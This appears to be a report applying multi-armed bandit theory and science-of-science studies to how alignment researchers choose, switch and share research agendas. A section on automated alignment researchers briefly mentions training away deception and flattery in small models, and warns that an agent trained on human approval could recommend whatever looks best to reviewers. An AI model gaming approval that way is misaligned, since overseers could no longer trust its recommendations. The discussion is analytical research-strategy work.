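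She could patch the rule by adding a bonus to whichever agenda she is on, but a score computed from each agenda alone would still leave out the alternatives, which affect how long she stays. Suppose a new agenda gives 1.3 results a year and entering it loses her half a result. If she stays for ten years, she averages 1.25 results a year after subtracting that loss. If something better draws her away after one year, she averages 0.8. How long she stayed didn't matter when she could leave an agenda and resume it later without loss.

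In practice, the index is still a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. She then has to ask how long she would stay with each option, which requires considering the whole field.

### The price of learning by switching

Switching costs also limit what even the best plan can achieve. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied a game in which a player picks one option each round. Before the game starts, an opponent chooses a loss from 0 to 1 for each option in every round. The player sees only the loss on the option she picked, and each switch adds 1 to her total loss. Her regret is that total minus what she would have lost by holding the best option throughout.

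When switching is free, a good plan keeps the worst-case regret over T rounds to the order of T^(1/2). Dekel and colleagues proved that a cost per switch raises it to the order of T^(2/3), even for the best plan. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret rises from 32 to 100 over 1,000 rounds, and from 1,000 to 10,000 over a million rounds.

The larger figure comes from a compromise between switching less and choosing well. If the player keeps each option for a block of B rounds, she switches at most T/B times, but she makes fewer and bigger choices, so her regret from choosing badly rises to about √(TB). The total is smallest when B is around T^(1/3). With 1,000 rounds, she would hold each option for ten rounds at a time, and her switching costs and regret from choosing badly would come to about 100 each.

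Dekel and colleagues built a hard case to show that nobody can do much better. The values of all the options drift up and down together, and one option is always slightly better than the rest. A player who stays with one option sees the drift but can't tell whether hers is the best one. She can find out only by switching, and each switch carries a penalty.

Alignment researchers have a version of this problem. If a new generation of models makes every agenda more productive, a researcher who has a good year can't tell how much her agenda contributed. If she switched agendas just before the new models arrived, she may give the switch too much credit.

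In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) worked out the exact rate, which is lower than T^(2/3) by a logarithmic factor, and so showed that simple blocks aren't quite the best plan. Gan's player switches up to four times within each block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to what she sees just before and just after a switch, when the common level has had little time to drift. A researcher would find this hard to copy, because her first months on a new agenda, when drift least distorts the comparison with the old one, are also the months when she is still learning.

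The player can also learn by watching other people. If she could see the losses on every option, including those she didn't choose, her worst-case regret would stay on the order of T^(1/2) even with switching costs. Researchers who read each other's results get some of this information. When a field publishes its failures, researchers have less need to switch agendas to find out what works.

### A stable world needs few switches

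Those losses arise because the options can change arbitrarily. Dekel and colleagues note that if each option's payoff varies only at random around a fixed average, the player can sample k options one after another and identify the best with at most k − 1 switches. Work on "batched" bandits, where the player may revise her plan only a few times, similarly suggests that a few changes are nearly as good as constant adjustment when average payoffs stay fixed.

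A player has two options, one that succeeds in 60% of rounds and one that succeeds in 40%, but she doesn't know which is which. She tries each 50 times, then stays with the one that has the better record for the remaining 900 rounds, so she switches only once or twice. She will pick the wrong one about 2% of the time. On average she gets 586 successes, compared with 600 if she had known the better option from the start, so a better switching strategy could gain her at most 14 more on average.

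These figures don't apply directly to a career. Dekel's rates describe worst cases over very many rounds, and a researcher who chooses an agenda a dozen times can't try anything 50 times. But the figures do help distinguish uncertainty from change as reasons for switching often. If agendas are fairly stable and researchers are just unsure how good they are, a few long trials are enough. When conditions keep changing, frequent switches can be worthwhile, but only if the researcher learns something from each one that she couldn't have learned by reading.

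### Agendas that pay more with practice

The standard bandit problem assumes that working on an agenda doesn't change its expected reward, but in a "rising" bandit the reward grows with continued work. Research skill often grows this way, so the results of a short trial will understate what the agenda could yield later.

Compare a steady agenda, which gives six results every year, with a rising one.

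| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agenda, total so far | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Rising agenda, results that year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rising agenda, total so far | 2 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 43 |

After a year on each, a researcher would judge the steady agenda three times as good as the rising one. The rising agenda's yearly output matches the steady one's in the third year, and its total output pulls ahead in the seventh. Whether she should take it up depends on how long she is likely to have. If the window for useful work has a 10% chance of closing each year, the rising agenda is worth about 13% more over the long run. If the chance is 20%, the steady agenda is worth slightly more.

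A longer trial helps because it shows her how fast an agenda's output is growing as well as how much it produces now. Models of rising bandits often assume that the yearly improvement never grows, so her latest gain limits how fast output can rise from then on. Two agendas might each give two results in their first year. If one gives four in its second year, it could beat the steady agenda by its fourth. If the other gives two and a half, it can't reach the steady agenda's six a year before its ninth, and she can reasonably leave it.

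Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration allows a much shorter trial than this. The trial can show whether a direction yields any promising early results for the person exploring it now, but it is very little evidence of what that person could do with it after three years.

Splitting her time also lowers her output. She gets 35 results from six years on the rising agenda, but 24 from three years on each of two equally good rising agendas if nothing she learns on one helps with the other. When a whole field rotates like this, its output can fall by almost a third even if its mix of agendas stays the same.

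The assumption that improvements shrink over time fits some kinds of research better than others. An engineer who builds evaluations probably does improve quickly at first and then more slowly. A theorist may produce nothing for six years and then prove the theorem. Her rate of improvement in the second year would have been zero whether or not she was going to succeed, so she has to judge years without results by how soon a sound agenda should produce them.

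### What happened to scientists who moved

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, tried to measure how changing direction affects the impact of researchers' work across science as a whole. They looked at millions of papers and patents and estimated how far each was from its authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited with those the same authors had cited before. The impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers moved. Hill and colleagues found this pivot penalty in nearly every field, and it has grown over the past five decades.

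Scientists don't move at random. One might leave because her old line of research has stopped yielding results or because she wasn't doing well, and her later papers might have had little impact wherever she went. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by studying outside shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew many researchers into unfamiliar subjects at once. Those researchers' papers also had substantially less impact. This is good evidence that the distance of a move itself reduces impact, at least for people who move in a hurry.

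Impact can differ from quality, though. A newcomer has fewer friends and no reputation in the new field, so other researchers may cite her less even when her work is as good. This hurts her citation count more than it hurts alignment, provided that the people who could use the result hear about it.

The penalty for switching is usually explained by the expertise, contacts and standing that established scientists leave behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants who were changing discipline also faced a penalty in admissions, although they had hardly any of these to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

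Admitted students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate than others, and no more likely to have exceptional publications or citations. An admissions committee could still be wrong to doubt such applicants, but these results don't show that it is. The finding on publications and citations weakens the case for switching as a high-variance bet, because it shows no sign of occasional great successes that would make up for the ordinary failures. However, these students moved between whole disciplines, which is much further than most alignment researchers move.

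*Become a better you* (2021) found the opposite correlation. It grouped scientists by how much their research direction had changed, and compared the average citations of each scientist's later papers with those of her earlier ones. The more a scientist had changed direction, the more her average citations had improved.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because one compares papers and the other compares work within careers. Someone whose early work got few citations has more reason to move and more room to improve. The 2021 study acknowledges that she may also have moved to a popular field, where papers generally get more citations. It shows that many people who moved did better afterwards, but not how they would have done if they had stayed.

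### Frequent switching and productivity

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 scientists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked any two of a scientist's papers that shared a reference, and treated the resulting clusters as topics. They then calculated how often a scientist's consecutive papers belonged to different topics.

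Most scientists worked on only a few topics. For half of them, more than 70% of their papers fell into their three largest topic clusters. The number of topics per career hardly changed over a century, but later generations switched between topics more often.

The most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average in roughly the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frequent early switching may harm a career, and that funders should encourage young scientists to concentrate on fewer topics.

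That advice goes further than the evidence. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a young scientist might switch often because her area is too difficult to be productive in, in which case low productivity would cause the switching. The sample also includes only scientists with at least 50 papers, so it leaves out most people who failed, including those who switched early, got nowhere and left physics. The results were similar for 15,373 scientists with at least 20 papers, but that group still excludes anyone who left early.

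Their measure also differs from turnover as this report defines it, because a physicist who alternates between two topics for 20 years switches constantly by their count but never leaves either topic. Zeng and colleagues say that scientists used to stay on one topic longer before moving to another, and now tend to work on several almost at once. So the century-long rise in switching may mostly be a rise in working on several topics at once. That has its own drawbacks, but it avoids one of the largest drawbacks of leaving a topic, because someone who keeps an old topic going still has the code and the collaborators when she wants to return.

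Zeng and colleagues also noticed that scientists switch least at the start of their careers and most about twenty years in. A bandit model with a fixed horizon suggests the reverse, since information is more valuable the longer someone has to use it. They guess that young scientists are trying to avoid failure. Hogg made the same point about cosmologists who need a job before they can take a risk.

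### Exploring, then settling

Neither switching nor staying may be what matters. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examined what 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors were doing just before a hot streak, a run of unusually high-impact work. For scientists, impact was measured by each paper's citations after ten years.

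For each person they calculated how evenly her work was spread over topics, before and during the streak. They then repeated the calculation on the same careers with randomly chosen starting dates for the streak, to see what chance would produce. Scientists worked on more varied topics than expected just before a streak, and on fewer than expected once it began.

Scientists were 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin a hot streak when they moved from a period of exploration to a period of focus. Their chances were below the baseline when they explored without focusing afterward or focused without exploring first.

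One of their examples is the chemist John Fenn, who worked on many topics before focusing on electrospray ionisation, a way of turning large molecules into charged particles so that chemists can weigh them. That work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The discovery may have come before the focus, so copying this pattern might not produce a streak. A scientist who happens to find something important will concentrate on it, and one who finds nothing will keep looking or settle for something ordinary. Focus would then be a sign that the exploration had worked. Liu and colleagues used a regression to control for career stage and individual characteristics, but that can't show whether focus produces the streak or follows from the discovery.

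Liu and colleagues report that scientists were less likely to settle on the topic they had tried most recently, or on the most cited or most popular one they had tried, which suggests they weren't just following their latest success. They also tended to explore in small teams and focus in larger ones. If alignment teams work this way, exploring is easiest before a large team has formed around an agenda, because fewer people have to move.

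This pattern fits the bandit models better than it fits a simple rule for or against switching. The player who tried two options 50 times each and then stopped also explored first and settled afterwards. The study doesn't show how long either phase should be, and a 19.2% increase in a baseline chance is modest.

### Are the costs lower in alignment?

Most people in these studies work in old fields where there is a lot to learn. Switching within alignment is probably easier. Much of the empirical work uses the same language models and programming tools, and similar training methods, so somebody who has spent two years probing a model's internals can build a test for deception without starting again. Most of the agendas are also young, and a newcomer can read the important papers in months.

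Gao says that researchers doing new work in machine learning spend most of their time fixing tools that break, and that this stays true as they gain experience, although they get bigger things done in the same time. Much of that general skill would carry over to a new agenda.

Teams can further reduce the disruption of switching by changing agendas together. When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering, its members kept their colleagues, their employer and their access to models. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to how much a lone researcher would lose by switching.

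Gao thinks many people stay in a niche too long. Academic careers reward frequent publication, and a professor with a reliable recipe for papers can pass it on to students, who finish their doctorates faster. He argues that staying in a niche this way reduces the scientific value of the work, and especially the chance of a big breakthrough, which takes risky bets, new infrastructure and many dead ends. He suggests that people with less need to publish should think carefully about trading some efficiency for exploration, though he isn't sure he fully endorses the idea.

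One reply to him accepted this about universities but argued that the effective altruism movement, which supplies many alignment researchers and much of their funding, makes the opposite mistake. A community that already has plenty of generalists gains little from one more, and specialists with hard-to-acquire skills are scarcer. Both could be right about the places they describe, since a researcher whose colleagues all change direction every year has more reason to specialise than one whose department has worked on the same problem since the 1990s.

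Early evidence is mixed on whether AI assistance makes switching easier by writing the code that a newcomer lacks. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article about caution in science, describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but their work leaned towards well-established fields. They may have used the tools to work faster in fields they already knew, or the researchers who adopt such tools first may be the ones who care most about output.

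Switching can carry a penalty even in a young field with little old literature, since applicants to doctoral programmes faced one before they had any expertise to lose. Their experience also suggests an easy remedy, which is to find somebody established in the new agenda before moving. An entire agenda may consist of a few dozen people, so one introduction could help a lot.

How long a switch takes also depends on its direction. Moving from interpretability to testing models for misbehaviour probably takes weeks or a few months. Moving from either of them to agent foundations could take years, because the newcomer has to learn the mathematics and then develop a sense of which questions are worth asking. A theorist moving the other way has to learn engineering, but she can do so in smaller steps and will see results sooner. If everyone makes the easiest switch, effort will drift away from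 theory even if nobody thinks less of it.

Newcomers are an exception, since they have to learn something anyway. Steering them towards a neglected agenda wastes little expertise because no established researcher has to switch. This works less well if the agenda needs experienced people to supervise the beginners.

Nobody has measured any of these costs for alignment researchers. Zeng's method needs only lists of papers and their references, so one could start with the papers Arb Research collected, though many of the researchers will have published too few papers for the clusters to mean much. A simpler measure would be the number of months between a researcher's last result on one agenda and her first on the next.

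## Agendas whose prospects change

A researcher can spend months switching to the best agenda and find two years later that it is no longer the best, even though what she learned about it was true at the time. An agenda's prospects can change because companies keep replacing the AI systems that alignment researchers study. Researchers learn little from running a scheming test on a model too weak to scheme, but may learn a lot from running it on the model's successor. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its pivot was timely partly because models had improved. Prospects can also fall, as they would for a method of extracting secrets from models if later models learned to resist it.

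### Arms that change while nobody works on them

The Gittins index assumes that an agenda stays as it is when left alone. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped this assumption in his "restless" bandit problem, where an arm can change even when no one is pulling it.

Suppose an agenda is either workable or not, and each year it has a 10% chance of changing from one to the other. A researcher leaves when she thinks it has a 10% chance of being workable. Even if her evidence was good, the agenda may have changed since she left. If she hears nothing more, she should raise her estimate to 30% after three years and 37% after five, and it should keep moving towards 50%.

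An agenda's Whittle index is the payment per year that would make a researcher equally willing to leave the agenda alone or work on it. As Niño-Mora explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023), it equals the Gittins index when resting agendas don't change. When they do change, choosing the agenda with the highest index is no longer optimal in general, and computing the best plan is intractable even if every change is predictable. Whittle conjectured that his rule gets close to the best plan when there are many projects and many workers, so it may suit a field better than a single researcher.

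An agenda's results can decline even when the world hasn't changed. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies arms whose payoff falls the more they are used. Leaving an agenda alone for three years won't replenish easy results that have run out, but waiting might be enough to revive an agenda that stalled because current models were too weak.

### Forgetting old results

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two ways for a player to rely less on old evidence. A discounted average gives each result less weight as it ages. A sliding window counts only the most recent rounds.

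Suppose an agenda gave a clear result in each of four years and then nothing for three. Its success rate over all seven years is 57%. If each year counts 0.7 times as much as the year after it, the rate is 28%. If only the last three years count, it is zero.

The sliding window also makes the player return to options she has neglected. Her rule adds a bonus to each option, and the bonus is larger for options she has tried less often recently. If she hasn't tried an option within the window, she has no record of it and must treat it as new.

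Garivier and Moulines proved that no policy can be best both when payoffs are stable and when they can change abruptly. The best policies for stable payoffs soon almost stop testing the options that look worse, so they are slow to notice when one of those options becomes the best. If payoffs can change abruptly, any such policy can lose on the order of T/log T over T rounds. The two forgetting rules come close to the minimum possible loss, which is on the order of √T. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds T/log T is about 1,100 and √T is 100.

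Choosing how much to forget is difficult because shortening the window to drop misleading results also discards useful ones. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that no window length achieves the best possible rate, even if payoffs change at most once.

*Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014) simulates an organisation that chooses among ten options, where random shocks sometimes reset the options' chances of success. A success counted as +1 and a failure as −1, so random choice would average zero. Over 5,000 periods, an organisation that kept all its evidence averaged about 0.2 when shocks were rare and almost zero when they were frequent.

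LiCalzi and Marchiori then let the organisation compare the older and newer halves of its record on the option it was using, and sometimes drop the older half if the two differed. This helped, and the organisation did significantly better in the long run if it also reset its opinion of every option it hadn't tried since the last time it dropped evidence. So when researchers have reason to think conditions have changed, they should reconsider the agendas they rejected as well as the one they are on. They point to research suggesting that people review their past rejections less readily than their past choices.

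### How often to try again

A researcher's familiar agenda produces six results a year. Another agenda produces ten a year in good conditions and none in bad ones, and she can find out which conditions hold only by working on it for a year. Each year there is some chance that conditions are reset at random, with good and bad equally likely. She stays on the second agenda while conditions are good and returns to the familiar one after a bad year. The table shows how long she should then wait before trying the second agenda again.

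| Yearly chance of a redraw | Years to wait after a bad year | Average results a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never try again | 8.0 |
| 1% | 24 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 7 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 4 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 3 | 6.3 |
| 70% | Don't try at all | 6.0 |

When an agenda's prospects change at a moderate rate, a researcher has reason to try it repeatedly, because a bad result goes out of date. But at a 70% rate of change, good results also go out of date so quickly that a good year is only weak evidence about later years, and a trial can't make up for the results she gives up to run it.

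*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an extreme example. A player earns a dollar for each head and can toss either of two coins. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. One toss shows which kind the second coin is, but there is a 99% chance that it is replaced before the next toss, so she should always toss the first. Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best, keeps testing the second coin and earns an average of at most 75 cents a toss instead of 99.

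Posen and Levinthal's *Chasing a Moving Target* (2012) makes the same point about companies. Continued change erodes what exploration teaches, so a changing environment does not always call for more exploration, though managers often say it does. They found that the best amount of exploration rises with the rate of change and then falls. LiCalzi and Marchiori dispute the rise. When the organisation in their model discarded old evidence, the best amount of deliberate exploration fell steadily as shocks became more frequent. This is probably because forgetting already sends the organisation back to its neglected options, so it gains less from extra random trials.

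The frequency of change matters separately from its size. A single large change, such as the arrival of models that reason in writing, is a good reason to try old agendas again. If changes that large happen every few months, researchers have less reason to respond to each one.

### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a researcher loses two months of output by trying another agenda, including the time it takes to move, and finds it 10% more productive than her own. She then gains a tenth of a month's output every month, so she comes out ahead only if the new agenda keeps its advantage for more than 20 months. If AI assistance halves the output she loses, the advantage has to last more than 10 months.

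Most trials don't find anything better. If one in four does, she loses eight months of output for each success, and the better agenda has to stay ahead for 80 months to make up for that, or 40 with AI assistance. The size of the gain matters just as much. An agenda that is 50% more productive makes up for a two-month trial in four months, so a researcher in a fast-moving field should mostly try agendas that might be much better than hers and ignore those that might be only slightly better.

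Faster progress in the field can cancel out the benefit of AI assistance. If AI halves the effort a trial takes but speeds up the field so much that rankings of agendas last half as long, a researcher is no better off than before.

### When new agendas keep appearing

The bandit problems so far have a fixed set of arms. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) describes a version with an unlimited supply of arms, where the player can return to an arm she knows or draw a new one at random from a "reservoir". She can never test them all, so she has to decide when an arm is good enough.

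*Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) gives a rule for choosing among arms that expire. The motivating example is online advertisements, which come and go too fast for anyone to test them all. In the simplest case, one trial reveals an arm's value. If the value is above a threshold, the player keeps the arm until it expires. Otherwise she drops it and draws a new one. The threshold is the long-run average reward she can get by following the rule, so she drops an arm if she would do better on average by starting again.

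If new agendas are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and an agenda has a chance p of expiring each year, the threshold is 1/(1 + √p).

| Average life of an agenda | Keep it only if its value is above | Average number tried before keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 years | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 25 years | 0.83 | 6 |

A researcher should be less choosy when agendas expire quickly, because she has less time to benefit from a good one. She also shouldn't start on an agenda she can see is about to expire, as *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* argues.

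When results are noisy, Chakrabarti and colleagues have the player give each arm a fixed number of trials, but leave early if succeeding on every remaining trial could not bring its success rate above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.67 and five trials, she would leave after the second failure. If she needs to find only one good arm, she can drop arms even sooner. Aziz and Jamieson (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, proved that a method works well even though it starts discarding arms after a single pull. However, each pull has to produce some evidence, and a first year of work on a theoretical agenda may produce none.

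This rule assumes that new agendas are as good as earlier ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues analyze only the case where the distribution of arm quality is known and doesn't change. If the first alignment researchers took the best ideas, new agendas will be worse than old ones. Suppose agendas last four years and the best new ones are now worth only 0.8. The threshold for keeping an agenda should then fall from 0.67 to 0.53. A researcher who still uses 0.67 will drop agendas worth 0.6 that she should keep, and will try an average of six new agendas, instead of three, to find one that meets her threshold.

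New agendas could also be getting better, since new models make new experiments possible. Researchers can't easily tell which is happening, because surveys of the field mostly leave out unpublished failures, which probably makes new agendas look better than they are.

### Shelving and returning

A researcher abandons an agenda when she concludes that it is unsound. She shelves it when she thinks it may be sound but has something better to do for now. The researcher who left a slow agenda while still giving it a 15% chance of being right shelved it. The distinction matters when agendas' prospects change, because a shelved agenda can become workable while she works on something else.

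Suppose a researcher shelves an agenda, and there is a 30% chance that new models will make it workable while she still has time to use it. Returning would then gain her ten months of output, before subtracting the time needed to restart. If she has to rebuild everything, which takes 12 months, she will never return, and the option to return is worth nothing. If she left good notes and working code, and can restart in four months, returning gains her six months. The option is then worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of output today, so she could reasonably spend several weeks on the notes.

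A researcher who stops working on an agenda should record what she tried, including the failures, in enough detail for someone to repeat it. She should also record why she stopped, because later readers should respond differently to "the idea is false", "current models are too weak" and "each experiment costs too much". For the last two, she should name the event that would make the agenda worth reopening, such as a model passing a particular test, so that others know when to look at it again.

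Some AI agents already work from notes like these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers that start every experiment in a fresh session and rely on a file listing what they have tried and how it scored. Before each experiment, the agent writes a "mini-paper" with the motivation, related work, training method and data, which it can't revise after seeing the result. A separate AI monitor compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the mini-paper if it omits a detail needed to repeat the work. The agents also share their results and code on a forum. In one test without the forum, the agents closed about 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%, although each condition was run only once.

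These experiments take half an hour each, and a mini-paper can probably capture nearly everything that matters about one. Nobody knows how much of a two-year theoretical project its notes would capture. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest an experiment that could help answer this. Researchers would take the meeting notes, drafts and code from a completed project and measure how well AI agents can continue it, compared with people.

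### AI that runs the trials

Chen and colleagues, who worked at or with Anthropic, offer the clearest evidence so far that AI can make alignment experiments cheaper. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used scores on public benchmarks to improve them.

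The best methods reduced all ten failures on the benchmarks without much loss of general ability. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Models trained with them also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

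An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI usage, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Excluding chips, five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, which is less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day.

Two other projects from Anthropic and its fellows programme support the same conclusion. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had Claude look for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, and the company said its agents outperformed human researchers. All three projects used Anthropic's models, so independent replications would be valuable.

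Making trials easier to run doesn't necessarily make them more varied. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When a judge rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the agents found one method that did much better on one failure in a separate audit, and another method that did worse on a different failure. So far these agents mostly improve approaches that people have already found, and do little of the sampling that a bandit player would want when trials are easy to run.

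### Which agendas get cheaper?

The agents need something to optimise, so Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks. They say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to judge. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, and some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. The agents could score 150 methods in two days because each took half an hour to train, but they might not finish testing one in that time if each test lasted a week.

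Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one. People can't reliably train AI on these tasks by rewarding answers they approve of, because they would also reward mistakes they don't notice.

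This difference could tilt researchers' choices even if their opinions of the agendas stay the same. Suppose rankings last about 15 months. If AI cuts the time needed to try a measurable agenda to one month, a 10% improvement makes up the lost time in 10 months. If trying a theoretical agenda still takes two months, the same improvement needs 20 months, which is longer than the rankings last, so the trial isn't worthwhile. Researchers who reason this way will keep trying measurable agendas and leave theoretical ones untested, even though they have learned nothing against them.

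There is a good argument for the opposite response. If agents can do the measurable work for $4 an hour, a person adds less by doing it too, and should move to problems that agents can't handle. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. People would then be most valuable where no good benchmark exists. Researchers who cared only about the field's progress would move to those problems, but a researcher who needs publishable results soon has an incentive to do the measurable work.

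Work that is hard to measure can also become measurable. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, giving agents something to optimise within days of the discovery. Some theoretical work is measurable too. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as a crisp task, so AI could make the proofs in agent foundations easier while people still struggle to choose the right definitions. Theorists who define their problems well enough would then benefit from this automation too, as those who hope to direct AI researchers with unfinished theory already expect.

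Bowkis and colleagues count deciding which agendas to pursue among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone has to judge whether each direction is worth continuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. An agent trained on human approval could learn to recommend the agendas that look best to its reviewers, which are usually those with frequent, precise results.

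## Dividing effort among many researchers

The best policy for one researcher will sometimes lead her to drop a sound agenda after an unlucky first year. A field can recover from that mistake if other people are still working on the agenda, but not if they all react to the same results and leave with her.

### Letting other people explore

Researchers publish their results, so everyone can learn from one person's trial. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit problem to several players who face the same options and can learn from each other's experiments. Information becomes a public good, and each player would like the others to provide it.

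Suppose ten researchers each get one result a year from a familiar agenda. A new agenda has a 5% chance of giving two results a year to anyone who works on it, and otherwise gives none. One researcher can find out which by working on it for a year. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, she expects to lose 0.9 of a result during the trial and gain 0.45 later, so the trial isn't worthwhile for her alone. But all ten would move if it succeeded, so the field's expected later gain is 4.5 results, for the same loss of 0.9.

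The problem remains even when she would benefit from running the trial herself. If the new agenda has a 10% chance of being good, she loses 0.8 of a result on average during the trial and gains 0.9 later. If a colleague runs the trial instead, she gains the 0.9 and loses nothing. She should therefore wait a year if she thinks there is even a 2% chance that somebody else will run it this year. If all ten researchers reason this way, nobody will run the trial.

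Bolton and Harris also found an opposite effect: players experiment more when they expect others to experiment later, because their own work makes the information from those later experiments arrive sooner. For example, a theorist might publish a partial result partly to attract people whose follow-up work she needs.

This encouragement works only if her trial makes her colleagues more likely to join in. It doesn't work when the only possible news is a conclusive success, because every year without news makes the others more pessimistic, and once somebody succeeds there is nothing left to find out. In the simplest version of this case, a group of players gives up at the same level of pessimism as a single player would, even though a success would benefit all of them. The slow theoretical agendas described earlier look a lot like this, so they are the ones a field is most likely to abandon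 too soon.

AI companies don't publish everything, so outsiders may be able to see what a company works on but not what it has found. They may then take its persistence as evidence that the work is going well. This might give the company a reason to continue, in order to draw others into the work and learn from them.

Free-riding is probably weaker in research than in the model, because a researcher who tries something new gets credit if it works. That credit can also affect how researchers divide themselves among agendas.

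### When the best agenda has enough people

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

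His point is that the twentieth person on the better method may add less than the first person on the worse one. In one of his versions, the chance that a method succeeds with n people is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. If only one of the two methods can work, the best number of people to put on the better one, out of N, is

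n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose the better method has p = 40%, the worse one has p = 20%, k is 0.2 and there are 20 chemists.

| How the 20 chemists divide | Chance that somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|
| All on the better method | 39% |
| 15 and 5 | 51% |
| 12 and 8 (the best split) | 52% |

When everyone uses the better method, the twentieth chemist adds 0.2 percentage points, but she would add 3.6 as the first person on the other method. With four or fewer chemists, all of them should use the better method.

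The chemists would settle into the 15–5 split if each cared only about winning a prize for the discovery and shared it equally with everyone using the same method. Some would leave the crowded method because they would have to split the prize with too many others. Kitcher concludes that ambition can partly replace a planner in dividing researchers among methods. He admits that this requires chemists to know roughly how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it.

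Ambition does less to spread researchers across methods if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose 40 chemists can choose between two methods, each of which needs ten people to reach its full potential and achieves very little with one or two. If all 40 are on the better method, each has a 1% chance of the prize. One who moves alone cuts her chance to about 0.6%, so she stays. If five move together, each of the five has a 2% chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because a director who switches methods takes her students with her.

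Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks this benefited geology. Similarly, an alignment researcher could have a good reason to work on an agenda they think is probably wrong, if nobody else is working on it.

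He also works out when a field should split between two rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be their chances of being true, p the chance that a well-staffed true theory overcomes its current problems, u₁ the value of having everyone on the true theory from the start, and u₂ the value of settling the question later. He assumes that putting everyone on the false theory does as much harm as putting everyone on the true one does good. The field should split if

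p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If p is 30% and u₂ is 80% of u₁, the left side is 0.24u₁. The field should split its effort if the odds are 55 to 45, but concentrate on the more likely agenda if they are 70 to 30. A deadline lowers u₂ because a late answer is worth less, so it gives the field less reason to split.

### When everyone sees the same bad result

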